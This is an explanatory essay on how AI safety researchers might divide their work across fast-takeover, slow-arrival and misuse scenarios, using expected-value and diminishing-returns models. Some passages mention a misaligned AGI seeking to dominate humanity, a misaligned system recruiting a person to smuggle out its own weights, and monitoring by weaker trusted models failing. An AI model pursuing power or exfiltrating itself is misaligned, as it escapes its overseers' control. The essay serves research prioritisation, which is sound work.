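# Individual expected-value maximization and the allocation of people across AI safety scenarios

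## What is the conflict between one person's best choice and the field's best allocation?

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field disagree about how such harm would come about, and many think several scenarios are possible. Each person still has to choose a project, and a project that would help a great deal in one scenario may be nearly useless in another. This raises the questions of how the field's people should be divided among the scenarios, and whether they will end up well divided if each person separately picks the work with the highest expected value. The expected value of a project is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

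Suppose a researcher can prepare for a fast takeover by misaligned AI, a slow arrival of powerful AI, or a world in which the main danger is people using AI to do great harm. She thinks the slow arrival is most likely, but that her work would achieve far more if the takeover scenario turned out to be real. When she multiplies each scenario's probability by what her work would achieve in it, takeover scores highest, so she prepares for takeover. If a hundred colleagues share her beliefs and skills, they can all make the same choice for the same reason, and then nobody is working on the scenario they all consider most likely.

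### The three scenarios

A scenario here is a description of how advanced AI might arrive and cause catastrophe. People use scenarios to decide what work to do.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive capacities, and counts an AGI as misaligned if its goals differ from the ones its designers wanted it to have. Because power and resources help with almost any goal, a misaligned AGI that could dominate humanity would have a reason to do so. The paper calls the result an "AGI takeover catastrophe": people lose control over their future, lose the chance to lead flourishing lives, or die out. The takeover scenario here is a fast version of this catastrophe. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, describes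 what a fast case might look like. AI systems do all of the research that improves AI by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds the decisive system, and no binding international agreement on such systems exists.

A slow world is one in which transformative AI arrives late or develops gradually. "Transformative" has no agreed threshold. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), uses it loosely for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Catastrophe, including takeover, remains possible in a slow world, but the setting is different, and so is the work that would be useful now. Ord suggests that by 2035 different companies may lead, the core technology may have changed, and unemployment from AI may have reached double digits. Founding a research field or training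 students has time to produce results over that kind of period. Forethought points out that detailed plans built on techniques that are ready today are much better suited to 2027.

In a misuse-dominated world, the AI does what its operators want, and they want something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give the example of a small group that uses AGI to take control covertly, or to manipulate whole populations into accepting its members as leaders. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), defines misuse more narrowly, as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, such as a hacker getting help with an attack on critical infrastructure. On that definition, a developer who seized power with its own system would not be misusing it. This report counts both cases as misuse.

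These scenarios can overlap. Shah and colleagues warn that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and they describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The slow world can also overlap with either of the other two scenarios, because it is defined by pace rather than by who or what causes the harm. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example below assumes that exactly one of the three will turn out to be real.

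### Probability, leverage and weight

Probability alone is a poor guide to what a person should work on, because people can be much better placed to influence some futures than others. In a talk on AI strategy, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called this influence "leverage", meaning roughly how much a year of someone's best work would affect the outcome if a given scenario happened. Forethought uses the word in much the same way. Here, it means, slightly more precisely, the expected good that a first unit of work does if a given scenario happens. The definition is limited to the first unit because later units usually do less.

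Multiplying a scenario's probability by its leverage gives its scenario weight. An invented example shows how far weight and probability can come apart. There are 100 identical researchers, and all of them hold the following beliefs:

| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Scenario weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover by misaligned AI | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Slow world | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Misuse-dominated world | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 |

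The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a survey or forecast, and the unit of good is arbitrary. Takeover is the least probable scenario but has the largest weight, twice that of the slow world, which is two and a half times as likely. This ranking is sensitive to the leverage figure. If takeover had a leverage of 2.5 instead of 5, the two weights would be equal.

A person can rationally prefer a less likely scenario on these grounds. Buck Shlegeris notes in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50% but still focus on surprisingly bad scenarios, because they expect to make the biggest difference there.

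The least realistic part of the example is that the researchers are identical. Leverage depends on who is doing the work. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that employees of leading AI developers should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if both groups assign the same probabilities to each timeline. The example leaves out such differences to show the effect of numbers alone.

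### What one more person adds

A scenario's weight is the value of the first person to work on it. The hundredth person faces a different situation, and the relevant quantity for that person is marginal value: the good added by one more researcher, given how many already work on the scenario. Marginal value usually falls as numbers rise, a pattern that economists call diminishing returns. One reason is that research fields contain problems of very different difficulty, and the easier ones tend to get solved first, as Cotton-Barratt argues in an essay on returns to research. Money behaves in a similar way. According to 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together*, the first $10 million for AI alignment research probably does more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. (80,000 Hours gives career advice and grew up within effective altruism, a community of people who try to work out through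 evidence and careful reasoning how to do the most good.)

The example needs a formula for this, and a square root is about the simplest one available. If w is a scenario's weight and n the number of people working on it, let their combined value be

V(n) = w × √n.

One researcher working on takeover then produces 1 unit of expected good, four together produce 2, and a hundred together produce 10. The nth person adds w × (√n − √(n−1)). On takeover, the first person adds 1.00, the second 0.41, the third 0.32 and the hundredth 0.05.

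The conflict appears when all 100 researchers choose takeover, where together they produce 10 units. If one of them moved to the slow world, the takeover group would lose 0.05 units, but that person would add 0.50 units in the slow world, ten times as much, bringing the total to 10.45. Further moves would also raise the total, up to the best allocation of roughly 69 people on takeover, 17 on the slow world and 14 on misuse.

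Economists who model innovation often raise research effort to some power. In the standard equation that *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) surveys, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research input raised to a power λ, which measures the returns to scale at a given moment. A separate parameter covers whether ideas become harder to find over time. The square root corresponds to λ = 0.5, while λ = 1 would mean that the hundredth researcher adds as much as the first. Because the equation describes technological growth rather than the good done by safety research, the literature supports the general shape more than the value of one half.

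It is also defensible to assume that returns diminish faster than a square root implies. Cotton-Barratt considers a field whose problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between a problem's difficulty and the value of solving it. If people solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total resources produces about the same additional benefit, which makes the returns logarithmic. A fivefold increase in resources then cuts marginal value to 20 percent of its earlier level, compared with 45 percent under a square root, so crowded scenarios would look even worse. But Cotton-Barratt adds that the approximation can break down near the beginning of a field, which is where a scenario with nobody working on it is. The square root at least gives a sensible value of zero there.

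Returns may rise before they fall, which would favor concentrating people. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* describes a framework in which an organization becomes more efficient as it grows, up to some threshold, and less efficient beyond it. If work on a neglected scenario follows this pattern, a lone researcher who leaves the takeover group might add much less than 0.50, because she would have no colleagues to check her results and no institution to build on. A group that moved together could do better than the formula predicts.

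### Single-player reasoning and the portfolio approach

Benjamin Todd described two ways of making such choices in 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* in February 2016. Under the "single player approach", a person compares what would happen if she acts with what would happen if she doesn't, and assumes everyone else will behave the same either way. Todd thought this had worked pretty well in the early days of effective altruism, but had started to fail once the community contained thousands of people who would change their behavior in response to one another.

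His post did not use the word "portfolio", but the longer 80,000 Hours article that replaced it, first released in 2018, adopted the term and credits it to Cotton-Barratt. Someone who takes the portfolio approach lists the best opportunities open to the community as a whole, works out the ideal allocation of people across them, and then considers how she can move the community toward that allocation. In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt applied the idea to AI. He wanted people to discuss together how likely each scenario is, how much leverage the community has over it, and how fast the returns diminish. Individuals could then look for places where the field departs from the ideal. He was thinking mainly about when advanced AI will arrive, but he thought similar reasoning could apply to the balance between accidents and deliberate abuse.

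The two approaches can lead the same person to different careers. 80,000 Hours imagines someone with a medical background who believes that AI risk is more pressing than pandemic risk. With single-player reasoning, she might go into machine learning or take a well-paid job so that she can donate. But the community needs someone to work on pandemics, and her medical background plausibly makes her one of the best people to do it.

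Single-player reasoning can still take other people into account. As 80,000 Hours describes it, a single player first predicts what the community will do without her and then takes the best opportunity that remains. If our researcher knows that the other 99 are working on takeover and will stay there, she compares 0.05 for takeover with 0.50 for the slow world and chooses the slow world, which the portfolio approach also recommends. Her reasoning goes wrong if she ranks scenarios by weight alone, as though she were the first to arrive, or if all 100 choose at the same time without knowing what the others will choose.

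Holding other people's choices fixed also distorts the estimate of a job's value when those people would respond. If she takes a job on takeover that a like-minded colleague would otherwise have filled, the colleague is free to do something else. 80,000 Hours proposes counting this by taking the value of the job, subtracting the value of what would have happened anyway, and adding the value of what the colleague does instead. The size of the last term depends on how much other people change their plans in response to one person's choice. Real communities lie somewhere between no response and complete willingness to swap jobs.

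The claim being tested is that individually sensible choices leave probable scenarios uncovered. Ord makes a version of this claim in his essay for Forethought, where he says that the professional communities working on AI already hedge strongly against its early arrival and may have gone further and begun to bet on it. He is not sure, because the full portfolio of work is hard to know. Cotton-Barratt conceded that the result should in theory be right if everybody analyzed likelihood and leverage properly and updated as others took up opportunities.

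Both remarks leave open what would count as evidence of a failure. A scenario is crowded when more people work on it than the best allocation would place there, so identifying crowding requires a headcount and some view of the weights and of how quickly returns diminish. In the example, no scenario is crowded even though 69 of the field's 100 researchers work on the least likely one.

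## Why might one scenario seem to offer far more leverage than the others?

In the invented example, fast takeover had five times the leverage of the slow world. People have argued about whether such gaps are realistic most explicitly in the debate over AI timelines. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing all the research that improves AI. Short timelines correspond roughly to the fast takeover scenario and long ones to the slow world. The debate covers misuse mainly as the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power.

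Writers on timelines usually use "leverage" a little more broadly than the definition above. They count a scenario as high-leverage partly because few other people will have prepared for it. The invented example accounted for other people's work separately, through diminishing returns. A leverage estimate that includes this neglect goes out of date as people act on it.

### Early attempts to put numbers on it

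Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argued that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving their own abilities and growing the field, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later decades. That advice works only if there is time for the later research, and Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, examined what changes if AI might arrive before then.

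He compared "AI soon", meaning within two decades, with "AI later", meaning in the five decades after that. The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing the problem times the chance that the extra work solves it. He assumed logarithmic returns, so one more unit of work adds an amount inversely proportional to the total, and the comparison becomes

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S).

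Here p is the probability of each problem, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total work each problem will have received by the time someone needs the solution. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The median ratios were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on AI soon is about three times as valuable, even though AI soon is less than a quarter as likely.

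This first model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. His second model assumes the opposite extreme, that work attracts more work, so a 1 percent boost today is still a 1 percent boost when the solution is needed. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has received so far, because the same addition is a larger percentage of a smaller total. The median estimate was that AI later had received three times as much work as AI soon. Multiplying 3 by 0.22 gives 0.66 as the value of work on AI soon relative to work on AI later, so work on AI later is about 1.5 times as valuable.

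Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the models. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, with a weak case for shifting toward AI soon. The data could hardly support a stronger conclusion. Eight people had estimated the probability ratio, but only five had estimated each of the other factors, and their figures for the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30. Combining the lowest estimate of every factor in the first model gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. These extremes may not match any one person's views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion.

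The factor of 10 for total work also depends on what everyone else does. If people responded to the first model by putting 3.3 times as much total work into the "AI soon" scenario, that scenario's advantage would disappear. His "soon" also extended to about 2035, which includes dates people now call medium timelines.

Discussion of the question then moved to online forums. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?* (November 2020), kokotajlod asked readers for help because he and many of his colleagues were rethinking their priorities and didn't know how the considerations balanced. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* (2023) turned the question into a personal exercise. The reader writes down her credence that AGI will arrive in each of 2027, 2032 and 2042, the plan she would follow if she were certain of each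 date, and how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe. She then multiplies each credence by the matching reduction and works toward the plan with the highest result, which is the "argmax" of the title.

The exercise was partly meant to correct a tendency among newcomers to drop everything for short-timeline projects, where many had too little research experience to add much. For them, multiplying probability by leverage could favor planning for longer timelines and doing a Ph.D. The post also recommends imagining the whole field following the same procedure and checking whether the result would be predictably wrong.

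### The case for short timelines

According to the neglect argument, if AI automates its own development by the end of 2027, most of the people who will have worked on making it safe are already doing so. Later risks can draw on many people who haven't yet entered the field. Delaney adds that the world is not taking a near-term intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI) very seriously, which gives outsized influence to the people who are. The shortage of people shrinks as people respond to it, but the shortage of time would remain even if the whole field turned to 2027.

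Preparations for a near-term scenario are also easier to target. Anyone preparing for 2027 knows which companies are likely to matter, roughly how their systems work and who holds political office. Forethought points out that many members of the AI safety community work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. These companies therefore have a good chance of adopting a new safety technique if they build the decisive system. Adoption is less likely if a government takes over development or China takes the lead.

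Forethought also expects AI takeover to be more likely on short timelines, because progress after automation would probably be faster. AI could speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs or greater chip production. Software is the fastest of these loops and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early intelligence explosion is likely to be fast. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to train and monitor stronger ones, and these plans work less well when capabilities jump. On the other hand, Forethought notes that today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align, and AI that arrives soon will probably be of this kind. Forethought still thinks it quite likely that risk is lower on longer timelines, but it bases this judgment on these arguments and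 has no measurements to support it.

However, higher risk doesn't necessarily mean higher leverage. Two items on Delaney's list support focusing on opposite scenarios, depending on how likely catastrophe is overall. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early AI, which is a reason to concentrate there. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may expect humanity to survive mostly in slow scenarios, where extra effort could succeed.

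Both views are consistent with the logistic, or S-shaped, curve that Delaney mentions. If the probability of success, p, follows such a curve as effort increases, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to p × (1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 50 percent, 0.09 when it is 90 percent and about 0.05 when it is 5 percent. Two researchers can therefore agree that short timelines are more dangerous but disagree about where extra work helps more. One who puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 50 percent in 2027 and 90 percent in 2045 should find the early case almost three times as responsive to her work. One who puts the same chances at 5 and 50 percent should find the later case about five times as responsive.

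Delaney also argues from option value. People who prepare for AI to arrive early will have time to change plans if it arrives late, but people who prepare for a late arrival may have no time left if it arrives early. The argument is even stronger if work aimed at short timelines remains useful when AI arrives late. The main exception is work that takes too long to fit into the last few years, such as building a community.

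### The case for longer timelines

More time allows resources to grow. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10 to 25 percent a year, and thinks this could continue. Eight more years at those rates, from 2027 to 2035, would make the community two to six times as large. Such growth is fragile, however. The money committed to the community grew by 37 percent a year between 2015 and 2021, but Forethought's figure falls to 24 percent without the funds from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

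Understanding of the dangers should grow too. Forethought notes that researchers have publicly analyzed some plausible dangers, such as coups carried out with AI, in depth only in the last few years, and another decade or two of work might reveal much better ways to help.

But growth also weakens the case for preparing for a late arrival. A community six times as large will need each of its present members less, and governments will probably have started spending on the problem too. The growth argument is therefore most persuasive for people whose work causes the growth, as in Cotton-Barratt's second model, and much less persuasive for a researcher whose papers would have the same effect on the field in either case.

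Work that pays off slowly is easier to defend. Forethought's examples include outreach to high-school and college students, support for candidates in state politics who may later reach more influential offices, and building an AI safety community in China. Delaney adds international agreements that require many steps in sequence. Such work may have almost no leverage if AI arrives in 2027 but a great deal if it arrives in 2040. Some of it has to start now to be ready in time, so the option-value argument does not justify delaying all of it.

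Delaney mentions two more advantages of AI arriving late. Many people in AI safety are young and will hold more senior positions by then. Also, anyone who thinks the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to calls for AI safety regulation may see better prospects under a later government. On balance, Delaney finds the case for focusing on shorter timelines a bit stronger. He suggests using "30th percentile timelines", meaning the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI will have arrived. He calls this very simplistic and says that, in theory, people should weigh their impact across all possible dates.

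### How multipliers change the weights

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (2026) attempts that weighing. Levin argues that the relevant date is when people will make the most important decisions about AI, and that those decisions will be spread over many years before and after any technical milestone. He gives each period a share of the total importance, multiplies it by an estimate of leverage, and rescales the results to total 100 percent. He calls the resulting distribution DIAL, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

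| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The period after 2036 has the largest share before the adjustment and the smallest after it. The unadjusted shares come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who endorsed roughly these figures in a conversation. They measure the importance of decisions made in each period, not the probability that AI will arrive then. Levin's approximate version of Greenblatt's forecast gives a 50 percent chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by March 2031, yet 60 percent of the decision importance falls after 2032. Many important decisions would follow that milestone, including how to use what AI makes possible.

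The multipliers have a much weaker basis. Levin defends their direction with the arguments about neglect and predictability, but he took their size from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker. He calls this crude and warns that the numbers are quite possibly "totally wrong", though he finds the arguments for larger ratios about as good as those for smaller ones.

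The reversal needs a large gap between the multipliers. The late period starts with 40 percent and the early one with 15, so the early multiplier must be more than 2.7 times the late one. Levin's is nine times the late one. With multipliers closer together, at 1.5 and 2/3, the adjusted shares would be about 24, 27, 21 and 28 percent, and the period after 2036 would still come first.

Some individual decisions are less sensitive to the size of the early multiplier than the ranking is. Levin considers someone who could take a master's degree in public policy during 2027 and 2028. The degree would make her 40 percent more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that. Suppose, for simplicity, that her work affects only decisions made in the same period. On the unadjusted shares, she would give up 15 points and gain 40 percent on the next 45, so the degree wins 63 to 60. On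 the adjusted shares, it loses 61 to 87. An early multiplier of just 1.2 would tie the two options, so she should probably skip the degree even if the true figure is well below 3, provided the rest of the example fits her.

The figures are less useful for planning a whole field. The multiplier of 3 partly reflects how few people will have worked on early scenarios, so it should shrink if many readers change their plans because of it. Levin doesn't claim that the field needs a large shift, since he isn't sure its present distribution is far from his adjusted shares.

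### Reducing takeover risk and improving what follows

Most of these arguments concern how much risk a person can remove. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill also consider how much good removing that risk does. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if humanity then loses most of the future's value in some other way, such as a dictatorship or a war, and those dangers may also depend on when AI research becomes fully automated. Taylor and MacAskill set aside the probability of each timeline and compare full automation in 2027, 2035 and 2045.

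They separate two kinds of impact. "Takeover impact" comes from making an AI takeover less likely, and "trajectory impact" comes from making the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing coups. Let P be the probability of avoiding takeover and K the value of the future if humanity does avoid it, on a scale where takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future as 1. If someone's work changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁, the total gain is

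(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is takeover impact and the second is trajectory impact. Each depends on a quantity the person may not be changing. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.0027 if K₀ is 0.27 and 0.0021 if K₀ is 0.21. Improving the later future by 0.02 is worth 0.018 if the chance of avoiding takeover is 90 percent and 0.012 if it is 60 percent. A date with high takeover risk can therefore be attractive to people who work on preventing takeover but unattractive to people who work on what comes afterward.

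To estimate K₀, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that reaching such a future requires avoiding several failures over roughly the next century. Each of them estimated the probability of avoiding each failure, given no AI takeover and no earlier failure.

| Step | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
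|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| People with good enough values hold some power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16.0% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or aggregation | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

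Extreme concentration of power means that fewer than 20 people control almost all of the world's resources. Values are good enough if they would lead, after sound reflection, to a near-best future. Reflection could fail if a society fixed its values too early, and aggregation could fail if groups with different values didn't strike bargains that benefit all of them. The final step is the chance of a near-best future once all the other steps have gone well. Taylor and MacAskill set it to 1 for every date because they had no strong view on how it varies.

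Taylor's reasoning for the first row shows where such a figure comes from. For 2027 she gives China a 10 percent chance of a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead that no rival can resist, and the United States an 85 percent chance. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50 percent after a Chinese win and 22 percent after an American one. Together these give a risk of about 24 percent, or a 76 percent chance of avoiding it. For 2045 she lowers the risk after an American win to 7 percent, because slower progress leaves more time to prevent a coup, but raises the chance of a Chinese advantage to 50 percent. These changes roughly cancel, so on her numbers this form of misuse is about as likely in a slow world as in a fast one.

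Taylor and MacAskill both assign the highest value to a 2035 arrival. Their estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, mainly because MacAskill sets a narrow standard for good enough values, but a factor that applies equally to every date doesn't affect the comparison between dates. The future after a 2035 arrival is 29 percent more valuable than after a 2027 arrival by Taylor's estimates, and 54 percent more valuable by MacAskill's. A person who works against takeover therefore has more leverage in 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by that much more than in 2035. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she needs to reduce the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in 2027 for it to be the better target.

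Taylor's published total for 2045 is slightly off. Her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14, so on her figures the advantage of 2035 over 2045 should be about 75 percent, not the 93 percent in her note. The order of the three dates stays the same.

Dividing the 2035 probabilities by the 2027 ones, row by row, shows which judgments produce the result. The note's main text gives the risk of extreme power concentration as the chief reason that the future is worth less on short timelines, but that row of the table raises the value of 2035 by only 5 percent for Taylor and 8 percent for MacAskill. The rows on values and reflection together raise it by about 25 and 47 percent. The note's explanation may still be right, because the row on values partly reflects less extreme concentration, such as rule by 100 people. But the rows on values and reflection are also the hardest to check.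 Taylor calls her numbers for them "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels particularly unsure about reflection.

The authors don't ask readers to rely on the ranking. They first expected later dates to look best, and changed their minds partly because they had underestimated how much the prospect of Chinese leadership would matter. They write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The important point for them is the conceptual one, that the value of preventing takeover depends on what happens next.

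### When leverage depends on the person and the work

Taylor and MacAskill accordingly give different advice to different people. They think researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately could plausibly reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more on short timelines than on medium ones. They advise these people to focus on the near end of a range from two to ten years, because experienced people would be scarce then and there would be little time to train others.

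Funders face the opposite constraint, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two while new organizations are still growing. With a slower transition, they might also be able to pay for large amounts of human-level AI labor on safety problems, which would absorb far more money than hiring people does. Taylor and MacAskill suggest that funders who want to prevent takeover should think about dates nearer to 2035.

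That advice can be compatible with Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, even though its subtitle is "why we should probably be spending more now". The paper concerns how fast to spend rather than which future to spend on. A funder can increase her grants this year and give them to training programs or institutions that will mature in the 2030s.

For people who want to improve the future after humanity has avoided takeover, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend focusing on timelines of ten years or more, such as 2045, because takeover seems less likely on those timelines and an improvement is therefore more likely to matter. They are unsure whether such people can achieve more or less at a later date. Understanding and resources should have grown by then, but the safety community will probably have less influence over whoever is building the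 most advanced AI. A large loss of influence could reverse the recommendation.

Suppose instead that one researcher in the invented example trains students, and that his leverage is 0.5 in the takeover scenario and 3 in the slow world. With the same probabilities as before, his weights are 0.1 for takeover and 1.5 for the slow world. A colleague with the original leverage has weights of 1.0 and 0.5. He should therefore prepare for the slow world and she should prepare for takeover, even though they agree on the probability of each scenario.

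These differences spread people across scenarios only to the extent that the field's members vary. If most of them are experienced researchers who can start right away, most will still focus on short timelines if they follow Taylor and MacAskill's advice. People can also end up in the same scenario by using someone else's multiplier. A multiplier of 3 for work before 2029 may suit a policy adviser who already has the right contacts, but a first-year student who adopts it may spend those years on work to which she can add very little.

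## If everyone maximizes expected value, must the field crowd into one scenario?

The field need not crowd into one scenario if everyone maximizes expected value. Cotton-Barratt concedes that the result should in theory be right if everyone updated as others took up opportunities. This holds exactly under five conditions: people are identical, they all want to raise the same total, they can see how many people work on each scenario, they choose one at a time, and each scenario has its own diminishing returns, regardless of how many people work on the others.

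### Why separate choices can reach the best allocation

Suppose the 100 researchers from the earlier example enter an empty field one at a time. The first chooses takeover and adds 1.00. The second would add 0.41 on takeover but 0.50 on the slow world, so she chooses the slow world. The third chooses misuse and adds 0.45, and the fourth goes back to takeover. After ten arrivals, seven people are working on takeover, two on the slow world and one on misuse. All ten believe that takeover has by far the largest weight, yet every scenario has someone working on it. If the rest choose the same way, the field reaches the 69/17/14 split once all 100 have arrived.

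The same thing happens with other numbers, and the proof is short. Let m_A(n) be the marginal value of the nth person on scenario A. Suppose the field has reached an allocation that no single move can improve. For any two scenarios A and B, the last person on A must then add at least as much as one more person would add on B:

m_A(n_A) ≥ m_B(n_B + 1).

No other way of dividing the same people can be better. Any other division would have fewer people in some scenarios and more in others, and the number removed would equal the number added, so each removal can be paired with an addition. Because returns diminish, removing someone from A loses at least m_A(n_A), the contribution of the last person there, and adding someone to B gains at most m_B(n_B + 1), the contribution of the next person. By the inequality, no pair gains more than it loses.

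The field will also get there from any starting point. Each person who moves raises the total, so the field never returns to an earlier allocation. Because 100 people can be divided among three scenarios in only a finite number of ways, the moves must eventually stop, and they stop only when no single move would raise the total.

The argument uses each condition. Because people are identical, the value of an allocation depends only on how many people work on each scenario. If people differed, the field could get stuck at an allocation where only a swap between two people would raise the total. Because people share an aim, each person will make any move that raises the total. Because they know the accurate headcounts and take turns, each move has the effect the person expects.

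Diminishing returns rule out a different kind of trap, in which the field would gain if several researchers moved together but not if one moved alone. Suppose instead that all 100 researchers are working on takeover, and that work on the slow world achieves nothing until five people do it, after which the usual formula applies. If one person leaves takeover, the field loses 0.05 and gains nothing. If five leave together, it loses 0.25 and gains 1.12. Researchers can be stuck this way even if they are all fully informed.

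### Ignoring the headcount

The simplest way to crowd a scenario is to rank scenarios by weight alone. If all 100 researchers do this, the field produces 10 units of expected good instead of a possible 12.05.

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) tells a story about chemists with this problem. They want to find the structure of an important molecule, and they can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that an individual has a better chance with crystallography, so they all use it, but only model-building could have found the structure. Kitcher, a philosopher of science, calls the gap between what is rational for each scientist and what is best for their community a "CO-IR discrepancy", for "community optimum" and "individually rational".

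How much the chemists crowd into one method depends heavily on what each of them wants. In one version, each wants to use the method that is more likely to give the right answer. In another, a chemist knows how many people use each method and wants to belong to the group that succeeds. This knowledge makes the crowding worse, because a larger group is more likely to succeed and so attracts still more people. In both versions, each chemist ignores how much she would add by joining a group.

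Kitcher considers removing the discrepancy by defining a rational scientist as one who chooses so that the community has the best chance of success. He finds this altruistic ideal rather different from what philosophers have traditionally meant by rationality, but it is close to what people in AI safety usually say they are trying to do. An altruist who correctly accounts for her colleagues' work would leave the crowded method without a planner telling her to.

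### Choosing at the same time

Even people who correctly count how many others work on each scenario can crowd into one if their counts are out of date. Suppose 50 people already work in the field, with 30 on takeover, 10 on the slow world and 10 on misuse. Fifty newcomers look at these numbers and choose at the same time. One more person would add 0.091 on takeover, 0.077 on the slow world and 0.069 on misuse. Each newcomer therefore chooses takeover, which would be the right choice if she were the only one choosing.

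Together they produce an 80/10/10 split. Had they chosen in turn, the first twelve would have gone to takeover and the thirteenth to the slow world, and the fifty would have ended at the best allocation. Yet 80/10/10 is worth 11.95, less than 1 percent below the best possible 12.05. More extreme splits of the same 100 people cost more:

| Takeover / slow world / misuse | Expected good | Shortfall from the best |
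|---|---|---|
| 69 / 17 / 14 | 12.05 | none |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 11.95 | 0.9% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 11.61 | 3.7% |
| 98 / 1 / 1 | 10.85 | 10.0% |
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 10.00 | 17.0% |

Near the best allocation, one more person adds about the same value in every scenario, so moving a few people changes little. The first people in a scenario add the most value, so the large losses come when a scenario is almost empty. If everyone moves into the takeover scenario, about 40 percent of the total loss comes from moving the last two people who were working outside it.

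That is partly because the square-root formula makes a lone researcher very valuable. If the slow world and misuse each needed five people before work on them achieved anything, a 92/4/4 split would be worth 9.59, less than complete concentration. A scenario would then count as "nearly empty" if it had fewer than five people.

Crowding can also shift from one scenario to another. Suppose a second group of fifty arrives and sees the 80/10/10 split. One more person would now add the most value by working on the slow world, so all fifty choose it. The split becomes 80/60/10, but the best allocation of 150 people would put only about 26 on the slow world. The shortfall is now 3.5 percent, about four times what it was after the first group. So a scenario can be crowded even if nobody thinks it has the largest weight.

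### Sharing one mistaken estimate

Taking turns doesn't help if everyone relies on the same wrong number. Suppose takeover's leverage is really 2.5, half of what the researchers believe, so its weight is 0.5 instead of 1.0. They choose one at a time, see every headcount and again arrive at 69/17/14. With the true leverage, that allocation is worth 7.90. The best allocation, with about 36 people on takeover, 35 on the slow world and 29 on misuse, is worth 8.38. The loss is almost 6 percent, several times what the first group of newcomers lost by choosing simultaneously.

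An error like this is also harder to notice, because a count of researchers would match the intended allocation. If people had formed their estimates separately, some would probably have overestimated takeover's leverage and others underestimated it, so more of them would have worked on other scenarios.

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher who models scientific communities, has studied how communication can remove that disagreement. The researchers in his models want to find the better hypothesis and have no selfish reason to agree. But when they all see one another's results quickly, a few misleading early findings can lead everyone to abandon the better hypothesis, and nobody collects the evidence that would correct the error. A less connected group is slower to agree, which leaves more time to test the neglected hypothesis.

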